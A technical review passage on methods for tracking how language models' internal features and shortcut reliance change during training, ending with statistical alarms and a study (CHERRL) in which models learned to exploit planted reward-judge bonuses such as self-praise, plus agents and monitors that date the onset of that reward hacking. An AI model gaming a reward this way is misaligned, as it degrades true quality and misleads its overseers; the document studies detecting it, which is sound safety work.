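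Two autoencoders trained on different checkpoints will number their features differently, so feature 312 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 312 in the other. Tracking a feature therefore requires a way to identify it from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers have done this by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints, by matching separate dictionaries afterwards, and by freezing the dictionary from the original model.

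### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with a single list of internal features for several checkpoints:

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + e)  x̂_c = V_c f + v_c

The sum runs over the checkpoints c. Each feature has one strength for a given piece of text, but a separate direction at every checkpoint. If a feature's direction is long at one checkpoint and close to zero at another, the feature has appeared or disappeared between them.

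In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study the pretraining of three language models with about a billion parameters each. They chose four checkpoints per model, at points where accuracy or activations had changed noticeably, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints.

To find the internal features that mattered for grammar, they used sentences in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They estimated how switching off each internal feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared the effects across checkpoints:

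RelIE at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints

In Pythia, a model with many published checkpoints, a feature that responded to the word "woman" scored 0.55 after one billion tokens of training, 0.10 after four billion and 0.34 after 286 billion. Another feature, which responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students", scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same points. In general, the important features responded to particular words or word fragments at first and to grammatical categories later. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many features specific to one language gave way to features shared between languages.

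Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at four billion and then levelled off, but new internal features kept appearing up to 286 billion tokens. A stable accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped changing how it does a task.

RelIE measures the use of an internal feature, so it is closer to reliance than a measure of encoding is. But it has the same weakness as explanation drift, since an internal feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both. The scores are also relative, so they would stay the same if every effect doubled. Bayazit and colleagues approximate the effects with integrated gradients, which they acknowledge don't guarantee a causal relationship. They report the scores without intervals, and their dictionaries each cover only two or three checkpoints, which is too few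 for a trajectory.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints. They applied it to weights instead of activations, which avoids running the model on any text. The weights come from the unembedding, or readout, the matrix that turns a language model's last activations h into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is h·w, where w is its row of the matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by:

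Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A model's answers can change because its activations have changed, because the readout has changed, or both. In three sizes of Pythia, the readout changed most between about step 500 and step 1,600, roughly the first 1% of pretraining. The researchers shifted their six measures of change in time at random to see how often the peaks would line up by chance. The p-values were 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04 for the Pythia models and 0.12 for a fourth model, OLMo-2-7B, so the evidence for that model is weaker. They also refitted the Pythia dictionaries with other settings, and 20 of 21 gave the same window.

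Information was present in the activations before it affected the answers. By step 512, a classifier trained on the activations of the largest Pythia model could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model itself still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance. The classifier therefore measured encoding when the model relied on that information little or not at all. In small models trained from scratch, He and colleagues raised the learning rate for the readout alone, which made the readout develop earlier and closed this kind of gap sooner, but they trained only one model per setting.

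The gap is largest early in pretraining, so it may not matter for a language model that is already fluent. It could matter for a classifier like BERT, which usually starts fine-tuning with an untrained output layer. The tag might be easy to read from the activations well before that layer uses it.

An internal feature's apparent history can also depend on which checkpoints researchers include. In one Pythia model, 24% of internal features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% showed this pattern when the researchers left out all checkpoints before step 256.

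### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models at seven checkpoints. They ran each pair of neighbouring checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and matched the features whose activations were most strongly correlated. Each feature could have only one match, and they rejected any match with a correlation below 0.5. A chain of these matches across checkpoints is a feature's life history.

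A correlation cut-off of 0.5 is loose enough that a chain of weak matches could join unrelated features. If feature A correlates with B at 0.5, and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. This is less of a concern for the most persistent features, whose activations at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their final activations.

The researchers found about 50 persistent internal features in each model, which kept their matches across most of training. To see whether these mattered more than others, they switched off whole groups at once and measured the increase in the model's loss, with bootstrap intervals from resampling the test text:

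| Group switched off | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Equally broad, less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent group clearly mattered most. In the smaller one, the intervals for the persistent and less persistent groups overlap, so the advantage of persistence is uncertain. Ablating internal features one at a time did not reveal these differences, and a tracker that ablates one direction at a time could miss similar differences.

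The activations of the persistent internal features settled long before their directions did. At step 1,000, the features already responded to much the same text as at the end of training, but their directions were barely more similar to the final ones than random directions would be. Matching features across checkpoints by direction would have missed most of them. Directions change a lot during pretraining, which is the stage studied here, but the result is still a reason to compare internal features by their activations as well as their directions.

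### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the changes during it are a poor guide to how much a model changes in fine-tuning. In an early study, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2025) followed internal features from a one-layer language model into two fine-tuned versions, one trained on children's stories and one on computer code, and then into a merger of the two. Later studies used larger models.

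In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six pretrained language models with their chat versions, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained an autoencoder on each pretrained model and applied it unchanged to the chat version. Its reconstructions were only 7 to 8% worse on chat activations and chat text, so the features it had learned still described the chat version fairly well.

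They then looked at tokens for which the two models' activations clearly differed, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each token, they compared the sets of internal features that were active in the two models:

overlap = number active in both / number active in either

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, rather than creating new ones. The reconstruction results support this, but the overlap is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it only on tokens whose activations had changed a lot. Some reduction was therefore inevitable, and they give no figure for tokens whose activations had hardly changed.

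In one model, they also tested whether the change affected behaviour. They identified internal features that had become more active on harmful requests, combined them into a single direction, and found that intervening on it altered how often the chat model refused. This is evidence that the model uses this direction as well as encoding it. The test required sets of harmful and harmless requests, so the researchers had to choose what to look for in advance. The study compares only two checkpoints per model, one before the changes and one after, so it can't show when they happened.

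Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, filled in some of the steps between. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four tasks and paused after every 400 training examples to compare its activations with those of the original model. A frozen autoencoder translated both sets of activations into internal features. The results for a late layer on the three tasks with 2,000 training examples were:

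| Task | Similarity of activations after 2,000 examples | Similarity of internal features after 400 | Similarity of internal features after 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence pairs | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask large changes in meaning, but a cosine similarity of 0.96 isn't very stable, since it corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The autoencoder also sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift in the activations can switch many weak features on or off. Applying random changes of the same size to the activations would show how much of the fall in similarity comes from this thresholding, but Chopra doesn't report such a test.

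The timing is more useful for a tracker. Between 59% and 81% of the total fall in similarity had happened by the first measurement, after 400 examples. Five evenly spaced checkpoints therefore missed most of the detail in the fastest part of the change.

Chopra also reports that safety training affected early layers more than other tasks did, based on 30 altered internal features in an early layer and 10 in a late one. These counts result from the procedure, because Chopra kept the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and the early layer had three such directions while the late layer had one. The similarity scores, 0.898 for the early layer and 0.707 for the late one, instead suggest that the late layer changed more. None of the scores has error bars, and they measure changes in encoding, not whether the model's answers depend on those changes.

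### The angle between a task and a shortcut

*Feature Drift* and Chopra's study look for any change at all. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, starts from a named shortcut and asks whether the network represents it along the same direction as the task. At every 10% of training, and at every layer, Singh trained one activation classifier to read the correct label and another to read the shortcut. If their weights are w_label and w_shortcut, the score is:

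entanglement = |cos(w_label, w_shortcut)|

Singh fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on data with three shortcuts. In one sentiment task, negative reviews were in capital letters. In another, reviews began with a speaker number that matched the label. In a sentence-pair task, word overlap was correlated with the label. When 99% of the reviews followed the capital-letter shortcut, Llama's accuracy on normal text fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. In late layers, entanglement was about 0.26 to 0.34 for capital letters and much lower for the speaker number, although the classifiers could easily detect both shortcuts. Singh takes this as evidence that entanglement indicates when a shortcut is harmful.

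The other results fit this less well. At 99% prevalence, Llama lost 30 percentage points of accuracy when the speaker number was missing, compared with a 15-point gap for word overlap, yet entanglement was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both. For capital letters, Llama had lower entanglement than Gemma but a larger loss of accuracy. The entanglement score separated the worst shortcut from the other two, but it didn't rank them by how much accuracy fell.

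Singh also says that rising entanglement sometimes comes before the loss of accuracy, but the study doesn't show accuracy over training, so this can't be checked. The sentiment classifiers were trained on at most 100 examples, with more than a thousand activations per example. Many different directions would therefore separate the examples equally well, and some of the change in the score may come from the choice among them. Plots in the appendix show additional seeds, but their titles describe the variation as "illustrative", so it is unclear how far they measure uncertainty.

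An experiment that penalised entanglement during training provides evidence that the angle affects behaviour. Accuracy without the shortcut rose in both models when the shortcut was capital letters or word overlap, and hardly changed when it was the speaker number. However, all four improvements were exactly 10.0 points, which would be a surprising coincidence, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

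### Finding shortcuts in the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, a method for naming possible shortcuts. It uses a pretrained model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. BEE adds a linear classifier with one list of weights for each class, and initially sets each list to the embedding of the class name. During training, the weights for "fire truck" move away from that phrase's embedding and towards whatever else helps predict the label.

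After training, BEE compares the weights with a list of concepts from captions of the training images. A language model first removes any concept that is part of a class's definition. For class k and concept c with embedding M(c), the score is:

score(k, c) = wₖ·M(c) − smallest value of wⱼ·M(c) over all classes j

A high score means that the concept favours class k strongly compared with at least one other class. BEE keeps the concepts above the point where the ranked scores level off, so nobody has to name a feature in advance or supply examples in which the shortcut fails. But it can't find a shortcut that the captions don't mention, such as a watermark or a faint pattern in the pixels.

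The score describes the classifier's weights, so Păduraru and colleagues tested some of the suggestions on new images. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, BEE had linked "firemen" to "fire truck". The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it labelled 93.4% of the pictures as fire trucks. ResNet-50, a network trained separately on the same photographs, recognised only 30.1% of the peafowl with firemen, so the association probably comes from the training data.

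These tests are close to matched pairs, but the generated pictures can differ in more than the added concept. When the researchers added shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%. Only 37.2% of the pictures received the expected wrong label, "American lobster", and about half received other wrong labels. The full drop in accuracy therefore overstates how much the model relies on the link between shrimp and lobsters.

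A cleaner test used medical notes, where BEE had linked the phrase "chest examination" to the absence of disease. Adding the phrase to every note reduced the classifier's recall for diseased cases by 2.2%. Because the edit was the same for every note, this drop is a direct estimate of the classifier's reliance on the phrase. It is much smaller than the estimates from the picture tests.

Although weight movement motivates BEE, the score uses only the final weights. A concept that was already close to the class name before training, as firemen probably were to fire trucks, can score highly without any movement. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate what the dataset contributes from what the pretrained model brings. While the pretrained model stays frozen, a tracker could compute the score at every checkpoint and subtract its starting value. If fine-tuning changes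 the embeddings of images but not of phrases, the two may no longer share a space, which would make comparing them meaningless.

### Comparison with the filter

The table compares these methods with a Kalman filter that follows matched-pair results.

| Method | What it measures | Checkpoints | Feature named in advance? | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhayalkar | Change in the ranking of words by attribution | 5 epochs | No, except to track the planted token | Spread over three seeds |
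| Bayazit and colleagues | Use of internal features in a task | 4, in pairs and triplets | No, but the task is | None for the scores |
| He and colleagues | Change in output weights, and encoding | 32 | Only for activation classifiers | Chance tests and refits |
| Stecher and colleagues | Lifespan of internal features, and their joint effect on loss | 7 | No | Bootstrap intervals |
| Galichin and colleagues | Encoding, and use in the refusal test | 2 | Only for refusal | None |
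| Chopra | Encoding | Start, then every 400 examples | No | None |
| Singh | Encoding, as the angle between two directions | 10 | Yes | Unclear |
| Păduraru and colleagues | Class weights, with follow-up tests of reliance | Start and end | No, but it must appear in captions or text | None for the scores |
| Filter on matched pairs | Reliance | Every checkpoint tested | Yes | Interval at every checkpoint |

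The filter is the only method here that estimates a model's reliance on a named feature at each checkpoint and gives an uncertainty interval for each estimate. It has not been tested on real fine-tuning runs. Its main disadvantage is that someone must already suspect that the model relies on the feature.

### Using the scores as measurements

The filter doesn't have to choose between matched pairs and these scores. It can use any score whose relationship to reliance is known. Suppose a score zₜ, such as the planted token's share of the attribution or BEE's score for a concept, is roughly linear in reliance bₜ:

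zₜ = α + λbₜ + uₜ  (uₜ has mean zero and variance R_z)

The developer runs matched pairs at a few checkpoints, regresses the score on the measured reliance, and so estimates α, λ and R_z. At checkpoints with only the score, the filter uses:

K = λP/(λ²P + R_z)

m = prediction + K(zₜ − α − λ × prediction)  C = (1 − λK)P

If λ is 0.5 and the errors uₜ have a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is as informative as a direct test with a standard error of 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, the same as the earlier unpaired test with 50 reviews per arm. If the prediction also has a standard error of 0.10, then K is 1 and the new estimate has a standard error of 0.07. A score that takes little compute could therefore be used at every checkpoint to update the estimate between direct tests, which take more compute.

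*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses related regressions in one of its comparisons. It runs each fine-tuning checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, converts the average activations into 256 internal features, and measures how far these have moved since the start. It then fits regressions that use this movement to predict how badly the model behaves on a separate misalignment test. A filter would need the reverse regression, with the internal score as the outcome, because R_z is the variance of the score when reliance is known.

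The relationship between score and reliance can change during training. In the Pythia results, an activation classifier could detect whether the subject was singular or plural at a point when the model did not use that information in its answers. λ was close to zero at that point, so a developer who had calibrated the score on later checkpoints would have overestimated reliance. Calibration should therefore include checkpoints from the beginning of the run.

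Scores without a sign or a level can't stand in for reliance in this way. Explanation drift, for example, measures how much the attributions have changed, not what they have changed to. It might still help to set the process noise, by letting the filter expect larger changes in reliance when attributions are moving quickly:

Qₜ = Q × (Dₜ/average D)²

A checkpoint with twice the average drift would then have four times the process noise, and the filter would give its measurement more weight. During a run, the average drift could be taken over earlier checkpoints or earlier runs. Scaling the noise this way would help only if attributions and reliance tend to change at the same time, which a developer could check on past runs with matched pairs.

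Crosscoders are awkward to use during a run because their dictionary is fitted to all the checkpoints together. Adding a checkpoint means refitting the dictionary, which can change the scores for earlier checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues estimated that fitting a crosscoder to just three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU. Freezing the dictionary at the start avoids refitting, but it may then describe the model less well as fine-tuning proceeds.

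Crosscoders and BEE may be more useful for finding suspect features. If BEE linked "firemen" to "fire truck" halfway through a run, the developer could add firemen to the designed regression. The filter would start from a very uncertain estimate of the new coefficient because it would have no history for it. But the earlier checkpoints are saved, so the developer could run the new matched pairs on those too and recover the whole trajectory.

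## How early can drift toward a proxy be detected?

A filtered trajectory describes how reliance has changed so far. To act on it during a run, a developer needs an alarm, which is a rule set in advance for when the evidence of drift is strong enough to pause training or test further. A false alarm is one that goes off when reliance hasn't drifted. The detection delay is the number of checkpoints, or training steps, between the start of drift and the alarm. Requiring less evidence shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

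### An interval and a tolerated level

One rule sets off an alarm when the filter's whole interval lies above a tolerated level, the most reliance on a feature that the developer will accept. In the five-checkpoint example, with a tolerated level of zero, the alarm goes off at checkpoint 4, where the estimate is 0.34 ± 0.25. With a tolerated level of 0.10, the alarm does not go off until checkpoint 5, because the lower limit at checkpoint 4 is 0.095.

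The interval rule tests whether reliance is too high, not whether it has changed. A pretrained model that already relied heavily on the tag would therefore trigger the rule at the first checkpoint. To detect drift, a developer should apply the rule to the change in reliance since the start of fine-tuning.

Repeated checks also produce many false alarms. A developer who tests 20 features at each of 50 checkpoints, using a 5% significance level, runs 1,000 tests and should expect 50 false alarms if nothing has drifted. For a single feature with 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Successive filter estimates share most of their data, so false alarms tend to occur at consecutive checkpoints, but the expected total is the same.

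Dividing the 5% by the number of checks keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. For 1,000 checks, the interval has to extend 4.06 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The estimate at checkpoint 5, which is 3.9 standard errors above zero, would no longer set off the alarm.

### Adding up small surprises

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 as a method for continuous inspection. It accumulates small deviations in the same direction, none of which would be convincing alone. For the filter, the deviations are the innovations, each divided by its standard deviation:

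zₜ = uₜ/√Sₜ  Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. The allowance k is the part of each deviation that the rule ignores, so W usually stays near zero when the filter's predictions are right on average. With the common choices k = 0.5 and h = 4, the five-checkpoint example gives:

| Checkpoint | Innovation | Standard deviation | Standardised innovation | Cumulative sum |
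|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.269 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.260 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.428 | 0.258 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 0.257 | 1.39 | 2.06 |

The sum reaches only about 2.1 by checkpoint 5, which is too low to trigger an alarm, although the interval rule with a tolerated level of zero triggered one at checkpoint 4. If later standardised innovations stayed at 1.4, the CUSUM alarm would come at checkpoint 8. The CUSUM rule takes longer than the interval rule but produces far fewer false alarms.

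A standard approximation shows how many fewer. If the standardised innovations are independent and normal with mean μ, the average number of checkpoints until an alarm is about:

[e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1]/(2Δ²), where Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166

Setting μ to zero gives the average time to a false alarm, and setting it to the size of a real shift gives the average delay. With k = 0.5:

| Threshold | Checkpoints to a false alarm, one feature | False alarms, 20 features over 50 checkpoints | Delay if innovations average 1 | Delay if innovations average 2 |
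|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 340 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 0.05 | 16.3 | 5.9 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 50 and roughly doubles the delay. But in a run with 20 checkpoints, a delay of 16 checkpoints would make the alarm nearly useless against a moderate drift. These figures assume that the developer knows the distribution of the innovations without drift. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) covers the harder case in which that distribution is only partly known. A developer who has estimated Q and R from a few checkpoints is closer to this case.

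The filter's process noise also limits what the sum can detect. When reliance climbs steadily by d per checkpoint, the innovations average d/K and have a standard deviation of √Q/K, so the standardised innovations average d/√Q. In the example, √Q is 0.10, so a climb of 0.04 per checkpoint gives an average of 0.4, below the allowance. Reliance could rise from 0 to 0.80 in 20 checkpoints without pushing the sum up on average, because the filter keeps adjusting its prediction to follow the climb.

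To detect slow drift, a developer can instead add up deviations from a fixed baseline. Suppose a large test before fine-tuning established that reliance on the tag was zero. Dividing the five measurements by their standard error of 0.20 and applying the same allowance gives running sums of 0, 1.25, 1.5, 4.0 and 7.0, which reach the threshold at checkpoint 4. But any lasting departure from the baseline, including a small one that the developer doesn't mind, will eventually cause an alarm.

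### The regression version

Brown, Durbin and Evans published a related test in 1975 for regressions whose coefficients are supposed to stay constant. *Recursive Stability Analysis of Linear Regression Relationships* (Dufour, 1982) describes the procedure. The analyst fits the regression to the first few observations, predicts the next one, records the standardised error and refits with that observation included. These errors are called recursive residuals. Dufour points out that the procedure is a special case of Kalman filtering, which in the notation used here has Q set to zero.

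The Brown, Durbin and Evans sum never resets to zero, and the analyst compares it with two boundary lines that widen over a sample of known length. For the five checkpoints, with the measurement error known to be 0.20, the sum ends at 4.1 and the 5% boundary at 5.7, so this test gives no alarm either.

In simulations cited in the documentation for the statistics program Stata, the test detected breaks early in the sample better with recursive residuals and late breaks better with ordinary residuals. To date a break, Dufour recommends examining the residuals themselves rather than the graph of their sum.

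The CUSUM should add up the innovations in the reliance coefficient instead of the errors in the raw scores. The original test mainly detects changes in a regression's intercept, which for the review classifier is its average score. If the tag's coefficient rises by 0.10 in a balanced design, the model's scores will be 0.10 higher than predicted for tagged reviews and 0.10 lower for untagged ones, so the raw errors cancel in the sum.

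### Dating a change

A change-point model assumes that reliance had one average level before some unknown checkpoint τ and another after it. The simplest version chooses the τ that minimises:

Σ (yₜ − average up to τ)² + Σ (yₜ − average after τ)²

The first sum covers the checkpoints up to τ and the second covers the rest. In the example, the best split falls between checkpoints 3 and 4, where the average rises from 0.20 to 0.65. This split reduces the total squared error from 0.283 to 0.040. The difference of 0.45 is 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant at the 5% level if the developer had chosen the split in advance. But the developer searched four possible splits, and correcting for this raises the p-value from 0.014 to as much as 0.055.

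A change-point model thus detects drift no sooner than the interval rule here, but it also identifies when the drift began. A developer can use that starting point to choose which checkpoint to return to and which batches of data to inspect.

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used change points to study pretraining. They trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints, up to step 30,800, on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. For each kind, they measured how much better the model predicted the grammatical sentences than the ungrammatical ones. In 24 of the 67, the model on average predicted the ungrammatical sentences better in both the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints.

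They suggest that early in training the model takes a shortcut, predicting each word mostly from the one before it. "About" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so the model prefers "Patrick is about to talk to" to the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to". By their own reading of the examples, this explanation fits 12 of the 14 kinds of error where they could judge it. They have not tested it by fitting a model that uses only pairs of neighbouring words.

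Manna and colleagues call their main dating method CUSUM. For every possible split of the run, it takes the absolute difference between the average gap before and after, and it selects the split where this difference is largest. Unlike Page's running sum, it therefore needs the complete run. The average date was step 5,542 for the 24 persistent errors, 7,351 for contrasts that were right from early on, and 20,367 for those that became right late. They conclude that a critical phase of learning ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000.

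The individual dates for the persistent errors don't support this well. None of the 24 falls between steps 5,000 and 7,000. Fifteen fall at step 350 or 1,250, the second and third checkpoints, and three fall at step 24,000 or later. A plain difference of averages tends to favor splits near the ends of a series, even in pure noise, because the average of two or three checkpoints varies much more than the average of many. Multiplying each difference by √(τ(T − τ)/T), for T checkpoints, would remove this tendency.

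A second method, from the ruptures software library, placed every change between steps 3,450 and 9,750, and the average step was nearly the same for all three groups. For one kind of question, Manna and colleagues' CUSUM method placed the change at step 350, while ruptures placed it at step 9,750. They preferred CUSUM because it separated the groups more clearly. But they had defined the groups by whether the gap changed sign between the early and late checkpoints, and CUSUM responds to differences between early and late averages, so it was likely to separate them.

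In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how abruptly an activation classifier's accuracy rises from layer to layer. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a change-point method placed a shift in this measure at step 256 of pretraining. Pythia's early public checkpoints double in step number, from 128 to 256 to 512, so the date could be wrong by nearly a factor of two. The measure also concerns encoding, and neither study had a known onset to check its dates against.

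### Planting the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs in which the cause of the hacking is known. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a judge, itself a language model, scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the clean score for an irrelevant feature:

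reward = clean score + α × b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has the feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They tested four bonuses on each dataset, for particular words, a rigid format, a polite tone and self-praise, which gave eight settings. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, and the researchers suggest that these features were too rare for the model to discover.

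| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Reference onset (range) | Early odds ratio | Date from the detection agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
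| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so 1 means no association. Hacking tended to start later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature occurs in successful answers, training reinforces it along with them, which makes the bonus easier to discover.

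The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but it comes from only six runs. The researchers also trained models with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in two of the settings and report that the relationship held, but their figures contradict this when the two settings are compared. At a bonus of 1.0, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.95 compared with 0.87) but a later onset (step 262 compared with step 70). The setting with the higher ratio also had the later onset at 0.3, and at all three bonuses when the ratio was calculated from the first 30 steps. A low early odds ratio is therefore not a safe reason to postpone monitoring.

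Some hacks spread quickly. In the case of the words hack on HealthBench, the share of answers with the feature passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 50 steps would have only one measurement during the rise, at step 100, and the hack would already be dominant by the next. In such a run, detection delay depends more on checkpoint spacing than on the choice of alarm. The format hack on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, which is slow enough for an alarm to accumulate evidence.

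The harm also varied with the bonus. Ordinary training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the word and tone bonuses, the model still finished slightly above its starting score.

### How sound are the reference onsets?

Wang and colleagues define onset using two signals. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the reward and the clean score. The other is the prevalence of the feature among answers with a reward of at least 0.99, which they measure by matching patterns in the text. They smooth both signals with a five-step moving average and define onset as the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common onset as the reference, with the earliest and latest onsets as its range.

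The two signals overlap more than this description suggests. By construction, the clean score cancels out of the gap:

reward gap = α × share of answers with b = 1

The gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 therefore correspond to 16% to 24% of answers receiving the bonus. Both signals measure how common the feature is, the gap among all answers and prevalence among those with high rewards. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the high-reward group, while one without it needs 0.99, so prevalence will usually pass its threshold first.

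For format on VerInstruct, prevalence reached 20% at about step 171, but the onset is step 301 even with the loosest pair of thresholds, so the gap must have determined the onset. An alarm at step 171 would count as 130 steps too early, even though a fifth of the answers in question already had the feature.

Neither signal shows whether the answers had become worse. The researchers' formal definition of reward hacking requires true quality to stop improving, but the onset rule doesn't use the clean score. The smoothing has a smaller effect. Its window is centred, so each smoothed value includes two later steps that a live monitor wouldn't have yet.

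Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers without knowing the training step, and their labels agreed closely. This is good evidence that people can recognise the features consistently, but it doesn't establish how common a feature must be before we can say hacking has begun. Wang and colleagues describe the onsets as operational references, not absolute truth.

### The detection agent

Wang and colleagues used these runs to test a language-model agent that searches training logs for hacking. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, criteria and total rewards, but not the clean scores or bonuses. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, then narrows down when the change began.

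The best version missed the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, an average of 20 per run. The format run on VerInstruct accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimate there still falls within the reference range. General-purpose coding agents built on Claude Code had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. In the worst case, one of them was off by 302 steps on a single run because it mistook longer answers for the hack.

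Two simpler monitors, which read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps, gave no alert in three of the six runs. On the other three, errors totaled 217 steps for the monitor without access to the rewards and 300 for the one with access. Both monitors were also unstable. On four of the runs, repeated trials of the monitor without rewards had a typical standard deviation of about 164 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

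The agent reads the complete log before it chooses a date, so these errors aren't detection delays. Its accuracy depends on examining the middle of the run. An early version with a different underlying model compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset at step 631, when the reference was step 116. The agent could also find the right period but misidentify the feature. For the run that rewarded a polite tone, its date was seven steps late, but it described the hack as padding with commentary.

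Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs with hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Testing it on the two runs without hacking would have been an obvious addition, although two runs can't establish a low rate. Even 60 runs without hacking and with no false alarms would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 5%. The paper describes at least 14 training runs and reports that they took about 2,000 GPU-hours in total, so 60 more of the same kind might take around 8,600.

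### Testing a dynamic regression

CHERRL would be a good place to compare a dynamic regression with a simple threshold on the shortcut's prevalence. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have made this comparison. The existing runs would need some changes first, because their shortcuts are features of the answers and prevalence measures how often those features appear.

An experimenter could give the self-praise bonus only when the prompt contains a planted tag. The model's reliance on the tag would then be the difference between its rates of self-praise on matched prompts with and without the tag, which a filter with a CUSUM could track. The plain rule would sound an alarm when the overall rate of self-praise reached, say, 20%. Between these tests, the filter could also use a score that takes less compute, such as that of the activation monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During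 Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026). That score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in a model's fine-tuning data.

The existing reference onsets would favour the plain rule because they are themselves defined by thresholds on smoothed prevalence. It would be fairer to run a much larger paired test at every step and date the rise with a change-point model. The competing alarms would use only small samples from widely spaced checkpoints, with no data from after the checkpoint being assessed. The experimenter should choose Q and the thresholds on separate runs, including some without a bonus.

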